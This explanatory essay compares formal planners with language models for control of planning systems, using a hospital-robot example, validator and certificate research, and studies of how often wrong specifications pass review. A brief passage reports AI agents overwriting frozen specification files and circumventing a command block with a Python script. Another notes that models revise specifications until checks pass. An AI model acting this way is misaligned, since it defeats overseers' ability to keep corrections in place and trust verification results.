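# Auditability or robustness: should a formal planner or a language model have the final say?

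## What does it mean to give a planner or a language model the final say?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. The traditional tool is a formal planner, a program that searches for this sequence using explicit rules about what each action requires and does. In the past few years, researchers have combined formal planners with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can take requests in ordinary English. The two components can produce different next steps, so the system's designer has to decide beforehand which one the system will follow.

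Some would give the planner the final say because people can inspect its rules and correct mistakes. Others favour the language model because they think it copes better when the world does not match what the designers wrote down. Both views depend on how a planner uses what people write down for it.

### A robot, a pharmacy and a ward

A hospital robot with one gripper might have three actions (pick up, drive and deliver) and the goal of getting a box of antibiotics from the pharmacy to ward B. A formal planner cannot start from that sentence. It needs a specification, which is everything that people write down for the formal component: the objects, the actions, the rules, the starting facts and the goal. The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that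 a PDDL specification has two parts. A domain file holds what stays the same from task to task, such as the types of object and the available actions. A task file (or problem file) holds the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

The robot's deliver action could look like this:

```
(:action deliver
  :parameters (?m - medicine ?w - ward)
  :precondition (and (carrying ?m) (robot-at ?w))
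  :effect (and (at ?m ?w) (gripper-empty)
               (not (carrying ?m))))
```

The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the robot may act, namely that it is carrying the medicine and is in the ward. The effects are the facts that the action changes. The planner's file defines delivering only by these preconditions and effects, and includes nothing about a nurse, a refrigerator or the time of day.

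If the task file places the robot and the antibiotics in the pharmacy, with the gripper empty and the pharmacy connected to ward B, the planner finds a three-step plan.

| Step | What must hold before | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the antibiotics | Robot and antibiotics in the pharmacy; gripper empty | Robot carries the antibiotics; they are no longer in the pharmacy |
| Drive to ward B | Robot in the pharmacy; pharmacy connects to ward B | Robot is in ward B |
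| Deliver the antibiotics | Robot in ward B, carrying the antibiotics | Antibiotics are in ward B; gripper empty |

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives general definitions of executable and valid plans. A plan applies actions a₁, …, aₙ in order from a starting state s₀. Each action produces the next state, sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ), where γ is the rule that applies an action's effects. A plan is executable if the preconditions of every aₜ hold in sₜ₋₁, and valid if it is executable and the final state sₙ satisfies the goal. "Drive, deliver" is not executable, because the robot reaches the ward with an empty gripper. "Pick up, drive" is executable but not valid, because the antibiotics end up in the gripper and not in the ward.

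A program called a validator can check all this mechanically. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes how the usual one, VAL, works. It replays the plan step by step, checking each action's preconditions, then compares the final state with the goal, and reports an error if either test fails. People trust validators partly because they should be much simpler than planners, but it is doubtful whether VAL is. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) points out that VAL's C++ code, which also has to handle actions that take time, is hard to inspect for bugs. The paper offers instead a validator with a machine-checked proof that it follows a short written semantics.

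Most planners are sound and complete, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, give this as their main reason for using them. Soundness means that any plan the planner returns is logically correct. Completeness means that it returns a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. When Corrêa and colleagues allowed three leading planners 30 minutes for each of 360 hard tasks, the best of them solved 234 and ran out of resources on the rest. When a sound planner runs out of resources, it returns no plan rather than a wrong one.

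### Where an error can enter

These guarantees cover the step from specification to plan, but not the specification itself. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) explains why this matters for ordinary software. It objects to the phrase "proof of correctness" for a proof that a program meets its specification, because such a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. Smith proposed calling it "relative consistency" instead. When we apply the same reasoning to plans, we can distinguish three places where the delivery can go wrong.

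The plan may not follow from the specification, as with "drive, deliver." Planners are built to prevent this error, and validators to catch it.

The specification may not match what the designers intended. Smith gives the example of a program that must split a number C into A and B such that A × B = C. Its designer enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program is proven to meet its specification, but the designer forgot to rule out the trivial answer. (Ruling out 1 would still allow −1 and −14.) The robot's goal, "antibiotics in ward B", has the same problem. A box left on the floor just inside the ward's door would satisfy it, but the designers presumably wanted a nurse to receive the box.

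The specification may also fail to match the world. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The rising moon was reflecting the radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the alarm because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. In the hospital, a cleaner may have locked the door between the pharmacy and ward B this morning. If the task file still records a connection between them, a plan that uses it is valid in the technical sense even though the route is blocked.

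Smith did not think more careful designers could close these gaps. Specifications rest on common sense that nobody writes down. A contract for a refrigerator will list its temperature, wattage and volume, but probably won't prohibit it from flinging projectiles when someone opens the door. Classical planning also simplifies the world before anyone writes a specification. According to *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), it assumes that only the planned actions change anything, that every action has a predictable outcome, that all relevant facts are observable, and that the world comes in discrete states. A hospital violates all of these assumptions daily. *Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains* (2023) therefore distinguishes a domain model's accuracy, whether it validly represents the requirements, from its adequacy, whether the planning language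 is expressive enough to state them.

Not every faulty specification is dangerous. If the task file leaves out the connection between pharmacy and ward, the planner reports that no plan exists. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists missing objects, inconsistent predicates and incomplete starting facts among the mistakes that planners reliably expose in this way. Such mistakes stop the system or raise an alarm. But if the file includes a connection that doesn't exist in the building, there is no warning. The planner returns a plan, the validator passes it, and nobody learns of the mistake until the robot reaches the door.

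Planners may protect against less than the word "guarantee" suggests. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson traces virtually all software accidents to unsafe requirements, that is, to the specification. Her claim concerns conventional software, and planning systems might differ, but nothing about how planners work gives a reason to expect that.

### Command, veto and ties

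A component has authority, or the final say, if the robot acts on its output when the components disagree. Suppose the locked door has a notice that reads "Closed for cleaning until noon". The language model receives this text from the robot's camera and proposes taking the service lift. The planner's file still contains the connection through the door, so the planner returns the same plan as before.

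A component has the right to command if the robot does whatever that component outputs. The robot drives to the locked door if the planner has command, and takes the lift if the model does, though the lift may not appear in the specification.

A veto is the right to block an action without the right to choose another. It can also belong to a gate, a fixed rule that allows or blocks actions without calling a language model. A veto is often the modest option, but it is only as safe as doing nothing. If a robot delivering antibiotics is made to wait in a corridor, it won't hit anyone, but the patient goes without the medicine.

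A right to break ties is narrower. It applies only when several options remain after the other checks, for instance when two routes pass the validator but the planner and the model rank them differently.

Different components of one system can hold these rights, so "the final say" can mean quite different amounts of power. An argument that justifies giving the planner a veto may be far too weak to justify giving it command.

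### Who translates, who proposes, who checks

Existing systems divide authority mainly in two ways. In one, the model translates and the planner plans. Liu and colleagues built the best-known early version, LLM+P. A human expert supplies the domain file. The language model, GPT-4, turns an English description of the task into a problem file, a planner solves it, and the model translates the plan back into English. A language model in this role is called a formalizer. On Blocksworld, a standard exercise in restacking blocks, GPT-4 planning alone with one worked example found a correct plan for 30% of the tasks, compared with 90% when it used the planner. Most of the remaining failures across the seven domains tested came from incorrect problem files, such as one that left floor tiles disconnected, which made the task unsolvable. When writing a problem file without a worked example, GPT-4 invented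 a predicate and left out the fact that a block was on the table.

The planner has the final say in this design, but the language model describes the task to be planned. The model's role has grown. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), an agent built on a language model writes the domain file as well as the problem file, then runs VAL and the planner Fast Downward and uses their error reports to revise the files. The reports help with syntax errors and tasks that have no solution, but they don't show whether a solvable file describes the task accurately.

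In the other design, the language model suggests a plan and a validator accepts or rejects it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose this design, which they call LLM-Modulo, in *Position*, partly in protest against using models "only as glorified translators". The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan, which a bank of critics examines. Hard critics test correctness, and VAL can do this job for PDDL tasks. Soft critics assess style and preference, and may themselves be language models. If all the hard critics accept the plan, it goes to the user or to the machine that will carry it out. Otherwise, a controller pools the objections and sends them back to the model for another attempt.

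The gains were large at the time. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that on average only about 12% of GPT-4's unaided plans worked, and that up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL brought success on Blocksworld to 82%. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tried the loop on travel itineraries with a limit of ten rounds and raised GPT-4o's success rate from 8.3% to 23.9%. For the other three quarters of the requests, the loop ended without an approved itinerary. When a veto fails in this way, the failure is obvious, but the user has no plan to act on.

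The proposal started from the premise that language models cannot plan. That premise has not lasted, but the design does not need it, since a veto makes sense over a skilled proposer too. The critics' model of the world does limit the design, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledged. A plan that passes VAL is correct by VAL's model, so VAL would not catch the locked door. In real missions, they wrote, critics can at best issue "no objection" certificates.

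### The two arguments

Auditability is the degree to which an overseer can find an error, locate its cause and make a correction that lasts. The argument from auditability runs:

- A1. Whichever component has authority will sometimes be wrong.
- A2. A planner's errors lie in its specification, which people can read, replay and edit.
- A3. A language model's errors arise from learned parameters that nobody can read or edit in that way.
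- A4. Over time, errors that overseers can correct cost less than errors that they cannot.
- Therefore the planner should have authority when the two disagree.

Robustness is the degree to which a component still acts acceptably in situations its designers did not provide for. A situation that the specification omits or describes wrongly is off-specification. The argument from robustness runs:

- R1. Every specification leaves some situations off-specification, and the system will meet them.
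- R2. In those situations a planner goes on returning plans that are valid by its rules and wrong in fact, often silently.
- R3. A language model more often acts acceptably there, or fails gracefully: the harm stays small and the model notices or signals that something is wrong.
- R4. Harm done before anyone can audit it outweighs the ease of repairing the specification afterwards.
- Therefore the language model should have authority when the two disagree.

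A person can accept both A1 to A3 and R1 to R3, since the planner's errors may well be easier to correct and the model's behaviour more robust. But A4 and R4 conflict over which kind of error is worse.

The literature can obscure this because planning researchers use "robust" differently. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, a survey of about 80 works, want verifiable planners to remain the backbone of planning and credit them with robustness, reliability and explainability. Robustness here means dependable correctness on a stated task, whereas R3 is about tasks that somebody has stated wrongly. Corrêa and colleagues come closer to R3 when they count handling incomplete specifications among the strengths of language models, but their experiments did not test this, because every task came with a complete specification.

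The disagreement over planners and language models is about auditability versus robustness if that question is a crux for both sides. *Double Crux*, Sabien's guide to productive disagreement, defines a crux as an underlying belief that could change the conclusion resting on it. For example, two people arguing about school uniforms may find that both would support uniforms if they prevented bullying, and oppose them if not. They still disagree, but they now know to look up whether uniforms prevent bullying. Here, a defender of the planner would have to change their mind on learning that its silent errors outside the specification do more damage than later corrections prevent. Someone who favors the model would have to do the same if it turned out to fail no more gracefully than the planner, or if nobody could stop its failures from recurring.

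Someone whose view doesn't change in either case is basing it on something else, probably planning skill, cost, or whether people can trust the model's aims. The best language models now plan as well as formal planners when the specification is complete. Planners are cheaper to run, since they need only a single processor core, while a large model needs a cluster of specialised chips. Distrust of the model's aims would be a reason not to give it the final say, however well it handled a locked door.

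## How is a formal planner's error traced and corrected?

The argument from auditability relies on premise A2: a planner's errors lie in its specification, which people can read, replay and edit. If A2 is right, an overseer who starts from a bad outcome should be able to reach the faulty line by a fixed procedure:

1. Run the planner again on the same files and confirm that it returns the same plan.
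2. Replay the plan in a validator.
3. Compare the replay with what happened, and look for the first action or fact that differs.
4. Edit the rule or fact responsible.
5. Rerun old cases to see whether the edit has broken anything.

### The spoiled antibiotics

Suppose the hospital robot delivers the antibiotics to ward B, and a nurse notices that the temperature label on the box has changed colour. The medicine needed refrigeration and has spoiled. An engineer retrieves the domain and task files, reruns the planner, and gets the same three steps: pick up, drive, deliver.

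The validator finds that every step is valid and that the plan reaches the goal, and the robot's log matches the replay. This rules out the planner and the motors, so the specification is the remaining possible cause.

Finding the fault within the specification is harder. In the locked-door case, the engineer would have found a false fact in the task file. Here every fact in the file was true, but the box warmed up on the way and the specification has no fact about temperature. A validator cannot identify the missing fact, so the engineer has to know that some medicines spoil when they get warm.

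Tools help more when an omission, such as a missing connection, stops the planner. In an example from *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, a language model used the planner's error report to restore a missing connection with one small edit. Training on correct examples raised the share of Llama 3.1-8B's well-formed files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%. Up to five rounds of repair using error reports then raised it only to 80.7%.

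### What the repair guarantees

The engineer adds a precondition to the pick-up action. If a medicine needs cold, it must be in a cool pack:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?m - medicine ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?m ?p) (robot-at ?p) (gripper-empty)
                     (or (not (needs-cold ?m))
                         (in-cool-pack ?m)))
  :effect (and (carrying ?m)
               (not (at ?m ?p)) (not (gripper-empty))))
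```

The engineer also marks the antibiotics as needing cold. Pharmacists do the packing and record it in the task file. Four deliveries show what changes:

| Delivery | Plan before the edit | Plan after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics without a cool pack | Three steps | None |
| Antibiotics in a cool pack | Three steps | The same three steps |
| Painkillers, which don't need cold | Three steps | The same three steps |
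| A new vaccine that needs cold, but that nobody has marked | Three steps | The same three steps, and the vaccine spoils |

The repair guarantees that no accepted plan breaks the new rule, in any ward or on any future task, including untested ones. The medicine could still get warm if the cool pack has already thawed, or if the robot gets stuck in a lift for three hours, since the specification doesn't represent time.

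The vaccine spoils because the planner follows the closed-world rule, which treats any fact missing from the file as false. The engineer could reverse the condition, so that a medicine needs a cool pack unless the file records that it is safe at room temperature. If someone then forgot to record a fact, the planner would find no plan, and the pharmacy would learn of the omission before the medicine left. But rerunning old cases would show that painkiller deliveries fail under this version until somebody marks painkillers as safe.

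Old cases test only the situations somebody has saved. *D-VAL* presents a tool that formally checks whether the same problems can be solved under two versions of a domain file, for any set of objects. This suits an edit that shouldn't affect the planner's behavior, such as tidying up the rules. The cool-pack rule is meant to change which problems can be solved, so the engineer still has to judge whether the changes are right.

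The guarantee also depends on the validator applying the rules correctly, which VAL has not always done. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) shows that VAL could accept an action requiring the fact `(P OA OB)` when the state contained `(P O AOB)` instead. Both lists of names spell OAOB when run together. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this error to construct wrong plans that VAL accepted. It had not shown up on the standard competition tasks, so ordinary testing would probably have missed it.

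Their alternative defines a valid plan in about 50 lines of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, compared with 224 lines of code in VAL. A machine-checked proof shows that their program accepts a plan exactly when the task is well formed and the plan meets the definition. It ran about as fast as VAL. The proof does not cover the parser that reads the files, and people still have to agree on the definition. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* notes that ambiguities in PDDL, for instance in how it handles types, lead to different interpretations of what counts as a correct plan.

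### When there is nothing to replay

After the repair, the planner will sometimes report that no plan exists, and the pharmacy needs to know whether that is true. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists three guarantees of an optimal planner: its plans are correct, no lower-cost plans exist, and any task it reports as unsolvable is unsolvable. A validator can test a plan's correctness by replaying it. Replaying a plan can't show that it has the lowest cost or that a task has no plan, because those are claims about every possible plan. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) found that a leading planner sometimes falsely reports that no plan of a given length exists.

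A planner can back up these claims with a certificate, which is evidence that a separate, simpler program can check. Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, describes the simplest kind for an unsolvable task. It is a set of states that includes the start but no goal state, and that no action leads out of.

If the antibiotics have no cool pack, no plan can get them to ward B. At the start, they are only in the pharmacy, marked as needing cold, and without a cool pack. In any state where these conditions hold, no action can change them, because driving leaves the antibiotics where they are, the new rule blocks the robot from picking them up, and the robot can't deliver what it isn't carrying. The antibiotics therefore stay in the pharmacy whatever sequence of actions the planner tries.

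That certificate is short, but a task with only 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion possible states, and the set an overseer needs may have no short description. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that certificates for "no plan" and "cheapest plan" can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which few researchers expect. Their checker, which handles actions that take time, had 30 minutes per task. It confirmed that 75 of 397 test tasks had no plan and ran out of time or memory on 311. The best unverified tool confirmed 146.

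Wang and Abdulaziz think that proving the whole planner correct instead is most likely infeasible if it must perform as well as the best unverified planners, because those use so many optimisations. It may become feasible, since AI models wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that extended their proof to numerical quantities.

A certificate that a plan is the lowest-cost one must also track cost. If each action costs 1, the certificate could give the minimum number of actions needed to reach each stage: one for the robot to hold the antibiotics in the pharmacy, two to hold them in ward B, and three to have delivered them. A checker confirms that the starting state respects these bounds and that no action can break them.

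Dold and colleagues showed how to get such certificates from A*, a standard search method that extends the most promising partial plan first. A* uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining cost. The certificate can be checked without assuming that the search or the heuristic is correct. For the two heuristics they studied, producing it slows the planner by at most a constant factor. As of January 2026, Nicodemus knew of no implementation.

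Some planners, including extensions of Fast Downward, can certify that no plan exists. However, their certificates apply to a simplified translation of the PDDL files that Fast Downward itself produces, so checking a certificate would not reveal a mistake in the translation.

### Who checks the checkers?

Some planners translate a task into a logical formula and pass it to a general solver. If the formula has no solution, no plan of the given length exists. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, shows what a certificate for such an answer looks like, using four clauses about x and y:

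1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. Step 5 adds the clause "x" and lists clauses 1 and 2 as its reasons. If x were false, clause 1 would force y to be true, which would make clause 2 false. Step 6 lists clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. So no values of x and y satisfy all four clauses.

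A solver can take a long time to find the right steps, but a checker only has to follow the named clauses in order. This keeps the checker small enough for people or AI models to prove it correct.

Philipp had AI agents write checkers of this kind and prove that they work. Humans reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that the program verifier Verus sent to solvers for 20 software packages. These packages were the project's own examples and checkers, so the perfect score does not show how well the method would work on other people's code. The checkers also accepted 15,662 proofs from clingo, a solver for answer-set programs (sets of logical rules), while another 31 runs produced no valid proof.

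The defects that Philipp found are more worrying for A2 because they affected the soundness of five solvers and three proof checkers. Clasp, the search engine inside clingo, reported that a program with two solutions had none. In another case it reported that a solution was optimal when a better one existed. One proof checker accepted an invalid proof that the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂" cannot both be satisfied, although making x₂ true satisfies both. The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption, so it produced a valid proof about the wrong problem.

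These errors were all in the tools' own code, not in a user's specification, where a planner's errors lie according to A2. They still seem to have been easy to correct once found. Philipp reported most of them on November 18, 2026, with a minimal example of each, and clasp's maintainers had fixed the two in clasp by November 21.

Certificates would not have saved the antibiotics, because a planner could have correctly proved that the original three-step delivery was optimal under its specification. Philipp likewise regards specifications as the remaining risk, since nobody can prove that a specification is adequate.

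### Explaining a plan by comparing models

A nurse who questions the robot's route probably won't want to read PDDL or a certificate. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan et al., 2017) argues that a system should not explain a plan only in terms of its own model, because people often have a different model of the task. In the paper's approach, the system suggests changes to the person's model that would make the plan optimal in that model too.

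Suppose the robot takes the lift instead of a shorter corridor because its file lists the corridor as closed to robots during visiting hours. The nurse doesn't know this. That fact alone explains the choice, because adding it to the nurse's model makes the lift the best route there too.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) formally defines an explanation. Let Mᴿ be the robot's model and Mₕ the person's idea of it. If a plan π* is optimal in Mᴿ but not in Mₕ, an explanation is an update to Mₕ that makes π* optimal there too. The definition assumes that the person reasons perfectly. People don't, but studies have still found these explanations useful in many situations. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites experiments with maps in which participants understood such explanations and thought them necessary.

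With the spoiled antibiotics, however, the nurse's model was right, because it included the rule that antibiotics must stay cold, which the robot's model lacked. Reconciliation usually changes the person's model to match the system's. Here that would remove the rule from the nurse's model, which would explain the delivery but leave the robot's error uncorrected. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) suggests that one could change the system's model instead. Comparing the two models would then reveal the missing precondition, but only if somebody had written the nurse's model down. Probably nobody had, since a hospital with such a document would presumably have used it to write the robot's specification.

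*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes a method that needs no model of the user. The user asks why the plan doesn't do something else, the system makes a new plan with that request as a constraint, and the user compares the two plans. For example, a nurse could ask why the robot did not visit ward B first. The system can't add the constraint "keep the antibiotics cold" to a specification that doesn't include temperature, but trying to add it would at least expose the gap.

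### What "auditable" covers

People who call planners auditable may have four properties in mind: determinism, readable rules, local faults and lasting repairs. A large planner has some of these properties to a greater degree than others.

A deterministic planner always produces the same output from the same input. Most planners are deterministic if the engineer fixes the version, the settings and any random seed, though a time limit can still change the output because a slower computer may complete less of the search. Determinism makes an error easy to reproduce, but no easier to understand.

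The specification's rules are readable, at least in the sense that each one is short and has a fixed meaning, though experiments would have to show how often reviewers overlook a wrong one. The search is much less readable. One heuristic that Dold and colleagues studied looks up its estimates in a pattern database, a table of costs for a simplified version of the task. If the simplified task keeps 20 yes-or-no facts, the table can have over a million entries, and an overseer who read them would hardly learn why the planner returned one route rather than another. A certificate can show that no other route has a lower cost, but not why the planner returned this route rather than another of equal cost.

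A fault in a specification is often local, but its repair may depend on or affect other parts of the system. The cool-pack edit changed one rule, but it works only if somebody marks every medicine correctly and pharmacists record every pack. Changing a rule can also change which of several equally good plans the search picks, and so alter deliveries that don't involve refrigeration.

The planner's greatest advantage is probably that a corrected rule stays corrected until somebody changes it. The correction can still be too narrow. Philipp found an error in how the solver z3 handles finite sets, and the error persisted in a version that already contained fixes for other errors of that type.

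Repairs are also less likely to last when a language model writes the specification. In LLM+P, the cool-pack rule would stay in the expert's domain file, but GPT-4 could write the next problem file without stating that antibiotics need cold. In *PDDLCoder*, the rule itself could disappear.

Engineers would have to keep the rule, and the facts it depends on, where the model cannot rewrite them. Philipp tried this by freezing each specification after review, but a test showed that agents could still overwrite the frozen files with ordinary shell commands. Philipp then blocked those commands, though an agent could still get around the block with a Python script.

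## How often does a wrong specification pass review?

The hospital's engineer found the missing rule about cold because a nurse had already noticed the spoiled antibiotics. Reviewers usually have no such clue. They read a specification before anyone uses it and judge whether it allows only acceptable plans. According to A2, people can read a planner's specification, but the argument from auditability works only if they also notice what is wrong with it.

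Researchers have often assumed that people can understand temporal logic specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described such specifications as interpretable, explainable or transparent. None of the papers had tested that claim on anyone but their own authors.

### Sixty-two people judge a game

Siu and colleagues therefore ran their own test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that specifies and checks systems mathematically. Each participant saw a grid for a game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team, written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. Participants had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win for blue, whether no plan could obey them, or whether a plan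 could obey them and still lose.

Blue wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home without running into red. Suppose one rule requires blue to be at the flag at some point in the first 30 steps, and another requires blue to be at home at some point in the same 30 steps. Fetching the flag and returning satisfies both rules, but so does starting at home, walking to the flag and staying there, because the starting position already satisfies the second rule. These rules are invalid because blue can satisfy them and still lose.

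After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60 and earned 67 cents per correct answer. Some cases showed the raw formula, while others showed an indented English translation or a decision tree.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading could expect to score 50%.

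Participants were usually right about the valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan instead of looking for a losing one. This is the worse kind of error for an overseer, because rejecting a good rule creates some extra work, while approving a bad one sends it to the robot.

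Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). But the 13 who knew the field well were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, so a manager could not have used their confidence to decide which approvals to recheck. Participants preferred the English translation, but neither it nor the decision tree significantly improved their accuracy.

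Professional reviewers might do better. All the participants were new to the task, had little at stake, and didn't know how often to expect a faulty specification. Experts in formal methods also rarely practise checking rules by hand. PDDL may be easier to review than temporal logic, since each rule describes a single action. But the hospital's engineer faces the same kind of question, namely whether any plan the rules allow would do harm.

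### Do training and better displays help?

Siu and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, all of which tested people with some training. Students in a course on specification read the symbols of the specification language Z correctly 89% of the time, but logical implications only 79% and incomplete operations 63%. Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. This group did better than the 62 participants above, but their question was easier and had two possible answers. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, they again found signs that people had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

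Vinter and colleagues found that years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Even computer scientists trained in Z sometimes reasoned about specifications as they would about ordinary language, and they were more likely to do so when a specification mentioned real-world things.

Newer work tries to improve the display. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes that the language model explain which part of the requirement each part of a formula expresses, and that a tool draw the formula as a timeline. The English display in the capture-the-flag experiment suggests that explanations alone may not help much. Timelines may help more because they show the reader a case instead of restating the rule. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing example plans next to the rules, asking reviewers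 which of several specifications is valid, and borrowing training methods from auditors, whose job is to find broken rules.

### What a name adds to a rule

Vinter's finding about real-world things fits a warning in McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which mocked AI researchers for sloppy thinking, including their choice of names. In a passage that *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes, McDermott calls names such as "UNDERSTAND" wishful mnemonics. As Ireson-Paine summarises the point, such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands something.

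McDermott was criticising claims about AI programs, but the predicates in a planner's file invite the same mistake. Here is the hospital's repaired pick-up rule without its names:

```
(:action a1
  :parameters (?x - t1 ?y - t2)
  :precondition (and (g1 ?x ?y) (g2 ?y) (g3)
                     (or (not (g4 ?x)) (g5 ?x)))
  :effect (and (g6 ?x)
               (not (g1 ?x ?y)) (not (g3))))
```

If the engineer renames everything else in the same way, the planner can return the same plans under new labels. But g5 was originally called `in-cool-pack`, which most readers will take to mean that the medicine is cold. Without that name, it is easier to see that g5 is a mark that somebody sets in the task file and no action ever removes.

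A reviewer could hide the predicate names for a second reading of the rules. This might be most useful when a language model chose the names, because a plausible name can make an incomplete rule look finished. The file itself would be hard to maintain without meaningful names. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) points out that unnamed predicates can make rules much harder to understand, and finds that language models can usually supply suitable names.

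### Specifications that language models write

People who write a specification themselves know what they meant, but when a language model writes it, the reviewer has only the request and the file. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such a file looks right but is wrong. It gave models a domain file and an English description of a task, and asked for the problem file. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the requested task.

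Planners and validators can supply the first two figures. For the third, Zuo and colleagues had to compare each file with a correct one. They turned both files into graphs of objects and facts, added any facts that each goal implied but left out, and checked whether the two graphs had the same structure. An overseer can't do this in practice, because someone who already had a correct file would have no need for the model to write one.

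The 24.8% figure overstates how badly GPT-4o misread the requests. Many of its files used object types that the domain file did not define, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. GPT-4o is also old, but studies of newer models have found the same kind of gap.

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, on scheduling tasks and logic puzzles. If the solver reported an error or found no solution, the model could revise its program up to five times. These revisions removed most of the problems the solver could detect, but left programs that ran without errors and returned wrong plans. In a hand-checked sample, most errors of meaning were constraints the model had written incorrectly (95% for Qwen3). For example, one program used 9:16 as a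 meeting time instead of the requested 9:18.

*TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write whole domain files, inferring the preconditions and effects of action rules from descriptions that deliberately left them out. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% for both preconditions and effects on a measure that penalises missing and superfluous conditions alike. Most of the errors were omissions. A planner is unlikely to expose a missing precondition, because removing a precondition only makes plans easier to find.

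A run can succeed even when its specification contains such a rule. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models write and revise PDDL files while exploring simulated buildings. They inspected the domain files from ten successful runs of a game in which the player searches rooms for a coin, and only three were complete. Five omitted a parameter from the rule for opening doors, and two omitted a condition about closed doors from the rule for moving. When models reused the files for new tasks, they succeeded in 20 of 30 attempts with the complete files and in 28 of 70 with the others. In the hospital, a driving rule that ignored closed doors would work until a cleaner locked a door on the route.

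Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, come closest to measuring how often a wrong specification lets an error through. They gave three models a written requirement and a C program, without revealing whether the program was correct. Each model wrote a formal specification, and a verifier checked the program against it. For the 903 faulty programs, a faithful specification should have made the check fail.

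Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Most of the other attempts failed visibly, because the specification was malformed or the verifier rejected the program for some other reason. But in 185 of 2,709 attempts, about 7%, the faulty program passed verification. The researchers classified 111 of these specifications as copying the program's mistake and 74 as too weak to expose it. Specifications from GPT-5.5 let 33 faulty programs pass, and those from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini let 83 pass. All three models ran with thinking mode off, so the best current systems would probably do better.

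This 7% is far below the share of wrong files in *Planetarium* that had a solution. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one plausible reason for the gap is that a muddled program specification usually makes the proof fail, while a muddled planning task usually still has a plan. Relying on a tool to detect wrong specifications may therefore be unusually risky in planning.

Giving the models the verifier's feedback helped only modestly. In the study's most elaborate set-up, which also had the model reason about the requirement before seeing the code, the success rate on faulty programs rose from 24.95% to 29.49%. When a check fails, the model has to determine whether the specification or the program is wrong. If it revises the specification until the check passes, it can write the program's mistake into the specification.

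*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) finds that existing methods mostly check whether a specification is well formed, and give limited help in judging whether it captures the original intent. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues tested 30 models on TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon have used to verify their systems. They concluded that the results were not reliable without expert oversight.

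### Nine theorems about the wrong statement

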